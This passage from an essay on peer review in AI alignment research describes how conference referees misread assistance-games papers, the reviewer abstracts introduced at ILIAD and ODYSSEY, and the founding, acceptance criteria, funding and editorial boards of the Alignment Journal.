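Outside reviewers can also mistake what kind of work they are reading. Lawrence Chan, the former Berkeley student who took a middle position in Hadfield-Menell's dispute with LessWrong, recalled conference referees doing this with his group's papers on *assistance games*, the family of models that includes CIRL. In these papers, the group describes a situation and considers what good behaviour in it would look like.

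According to Chan, one such paper compared assistance with the more usual approach of learning a reward first and then acting on it. Reviewers read it as an algorithm paper and "trashed" it as one. He had worked on another, about a helper and a person who is still learning what she likes. He remembered several reviewers complaining that it contained no algorithm, only a brute-force solution using standard software, and questioning what it contributed.

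The complaint makes sense if a paper claims to offer a faster method. The authors used standard software because they wanted to find out how a good helper behaves, and any solver would do for that. Chan thought the misreading came more from the norms of machine-learning reviewers than from poor explanation, since a later paper from the group described assistance games as a model in the first sentence of its abstract.

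Chan co-wrote the paper and was recalling its reviews years later, in an argument on Twitter. He had accused forum readers of the same mistake, so he wasn't defending the forums. He also thought the group could have helped its case by using the framework to analyse proposals its critics cared about, because readers rarely understand a framework until they see someone use it.

The first reviewer of MIRI's delay paper may have made a milder form of this mistake by asking why it didn't use the standard method. The outsiders who found the gap in the proof were also the least likely to know what the theorem was for. An editor who wants reviewers to know both the mathematics and its purpose has to recruit two kinds of reviewer, as Open Philanthropy did.

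### The Proceedings of ILIAD

In 2024, alignment researchers began to set up their own review systems. ILIAD is a conference for mathematical work on alignment, and about 120 people attended the first one in Berkeley that August. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an update for forum readers, gives the organisers' reasons for starting a publication. They wrote that some academics see alignment work as sloppy, prone to reinventing existing ideas and unwilling to face its strongest critics, while some alignment researchers see academics as slow, credentialist and reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers found substantial truth in many of these complaints.

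The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. This was barely external review by the definition used here, because the organisers didn't choose reviewers for their expertise.

They changed the system for the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether it was positive or negative. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of the project, later reported a cost of about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer authors after the conference.

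The more original change was the *reviewer abstract*, a public summary of an accepted paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. One reviewer of each paper wrote it for an extra $100. Reviewers were instructed to describe a fault instead of calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves. The organisers had feared quarrels with authors over the wording, but there were very few.

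Three of these abstracts are public as examples. One is about a paper on very wide neural networks with random weights. The paper proves that the network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when its *activation function*, the simple curve each neuron applies to its input, is not a straight line and averages zero over a bell curve. The anonymous reviewer called this "a fairly straightforward extension of known results, but one that is nonetheless useful".

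A short calculation shows why the reviewer thought so. In a very wide network, according to earlier theory, the signals for two unrelated inputs behave like two independent draws from a bell curve. After the activation function, their average product is the square of the function's average. For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the average is about 0.40, its square is 0.16, and the average squared output is 0.5. The next layer's signals for the two inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.16/0.5, or about 0.32. Shifting the function down so that it averages zero removes this correlation. According to the reviewer abstract, the paper uses this result to propose a conjecture that if a network has the rare property of never producing an all-negative output, there is a short structural explanation for it. According to the paper, the conjecture, if true,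 would give interpretability researchers a definite target.

The second abstract is about a paper by Demski on *reflective consistency*, the question of whether an agent using a decision theory would choose to keep using it. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009, and Yudkowsky suggested reflective consistency as a criterion in 2010. According to Demski, the first published proofs that updateless decision theory meets this criterion came in 2025. He found them unsatisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and offered a new attempt.

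The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that Demski's theorems "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny". They assume that an agent trusts itself to follow its own advice, and that copies of the agent can recognise one another and coordinate. The framework also treats one agent who might see either of two things like two agents who each see one of them, which suits updateless theories better than their rivals. Herrmann added that readers who hope for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic.

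He thought the more important contribution was a definition of a "fair" decision problem, meaning a problem that rewards or punishes an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about functional decision theory could use such a definition, because they disagree about which cases should count as tests.

Readers of these abstracts see the assumptions before they reach the theorem. The organisers picked the three examples to show the format at its best, so other abstracts may be less useful. Readers also learn nothing about rejected papers. An author who cannot accept the wording may withdraw the paper, so the worst criticism might never appear.

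### The Alignment Journal

The journal that followed is meant to be permanent. Its organisers, who use the forums themselves, argue that forums spread work very fast and that a few posts attract deep scrutiny. But they call the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and say that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review, which is close to premise 4 of the rigor objection.

The organisers plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each. One tentative schedule starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles the sum for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A reviewer who sends an excellent report on a 20-page paper two weeks early and writes its abstract would earn ($100 + $400) × 2 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The organisers think an average of $3,000 a paper is reasonable, because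 a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They acknowledge that payment could look like a way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and that editors might favour friends.

The Alignment Journal has three main criteria for accepting a paper:

- *Correctness*: proofs and arguments must be sound, and caveats must be as prominent as their seriousness deserves, in the abstract if necessary.
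- *Insight*: the paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems.
- *Value*: it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

The rule on caveats targets overstated conclusions. The journal doesn't necessarily require strict novelty, and will accept work that translates or combines existing results if it meets the criteria. A paper that brought the economics of incomplete preferences to alignment readers could therefore qualify without a new theorem. The journal also asks for refutations of published results and counterexamples to claimed guarantees, which few journals do.

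The journal welcomes conceptual essays if the argument is "precise enough to be wrong". Its editors will decline most essays that set out a research agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Every submission must already be on a standard preprint server, except for types of paper that the servers don't accept. Authors must turn a forum post into a paper before submitting it. Much of the writing that the rigor objection targets will therefore never reach the journal's reviewers.

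By early September 2026 the editors were inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Their announcement mentions no published papers. For now, outsiders can inspect only the project's reviews from ODYSSEY.

### How external a community's own journal can be

The journal's funding and organisation come mostly from people who already work on AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind support from NTT Research, a corporate research lab. The journal's legal parent is Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation that also hosts ILIAD.

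The journal's boards are more mixed. Christiano, who reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, is an adviser, and Kosoy, who wrote one of them, is a senior editor. Hadfield-Menell is also a senior editor, despite his quarrel with LessWrong. The eight senior editors also include Andrew Saxe, who works on theoretical neuroscience at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who leads a team at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry, advises the journal and now works on AI safety at OpenAI.

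A journal can provide external review even if the community it serves founded and funded it. Physicists run physics journals, and this is widely accepted. The journal's editors, not its authors, will choose the reviewers. Whether those reviewers have different blind spots from the author depends on whom the editors recruit.

In the earlier model, three reviewers with the same blind spots catch a serious error 47 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with an outsider who has the same 30 percent chance of catching every serious error raises this to 59 percent. A famous insider would improve the odds much less than the outsider does.

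Several of the journal's plans should help it find outside reviewers. Its organisers chose a journal partly because conferences draw reviewers from their own authors, and the organisers want people from neighbouring disciplines. Editors will usually invite at most one reviewer the author suggested, and software will propose candidates the editors may not know. Payment gives a busy statistician with no interest in alignment a reason to agree. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment, so the journal will offer to give their fees to charity.

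The journal also plans to announce submissions publicly and let anyone volunteer to review them, as the physics journal SciPost does. This could attract friendly reviewers. Volunteers' interest in a paper helps them read it carefully, but the organisers plan to announce papers on the Alignment Forum, their own website and social media, where most people who see them will already follow alignment research. Editors will check volunteers' expertise, and the organisers think the bias is probably much smaller than with reviewers that authors suggest.

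The journal has promised to publish aggregate data about its process. The data would be more useful if it included the share of papers with at least one reviewer who had never written for the forums or worked for an AI safety organisation. If that share is low, authors would still get competent, prompt criticism from paid reviewers, but most of those reviewers would have learned the subject in the same places as the authors.
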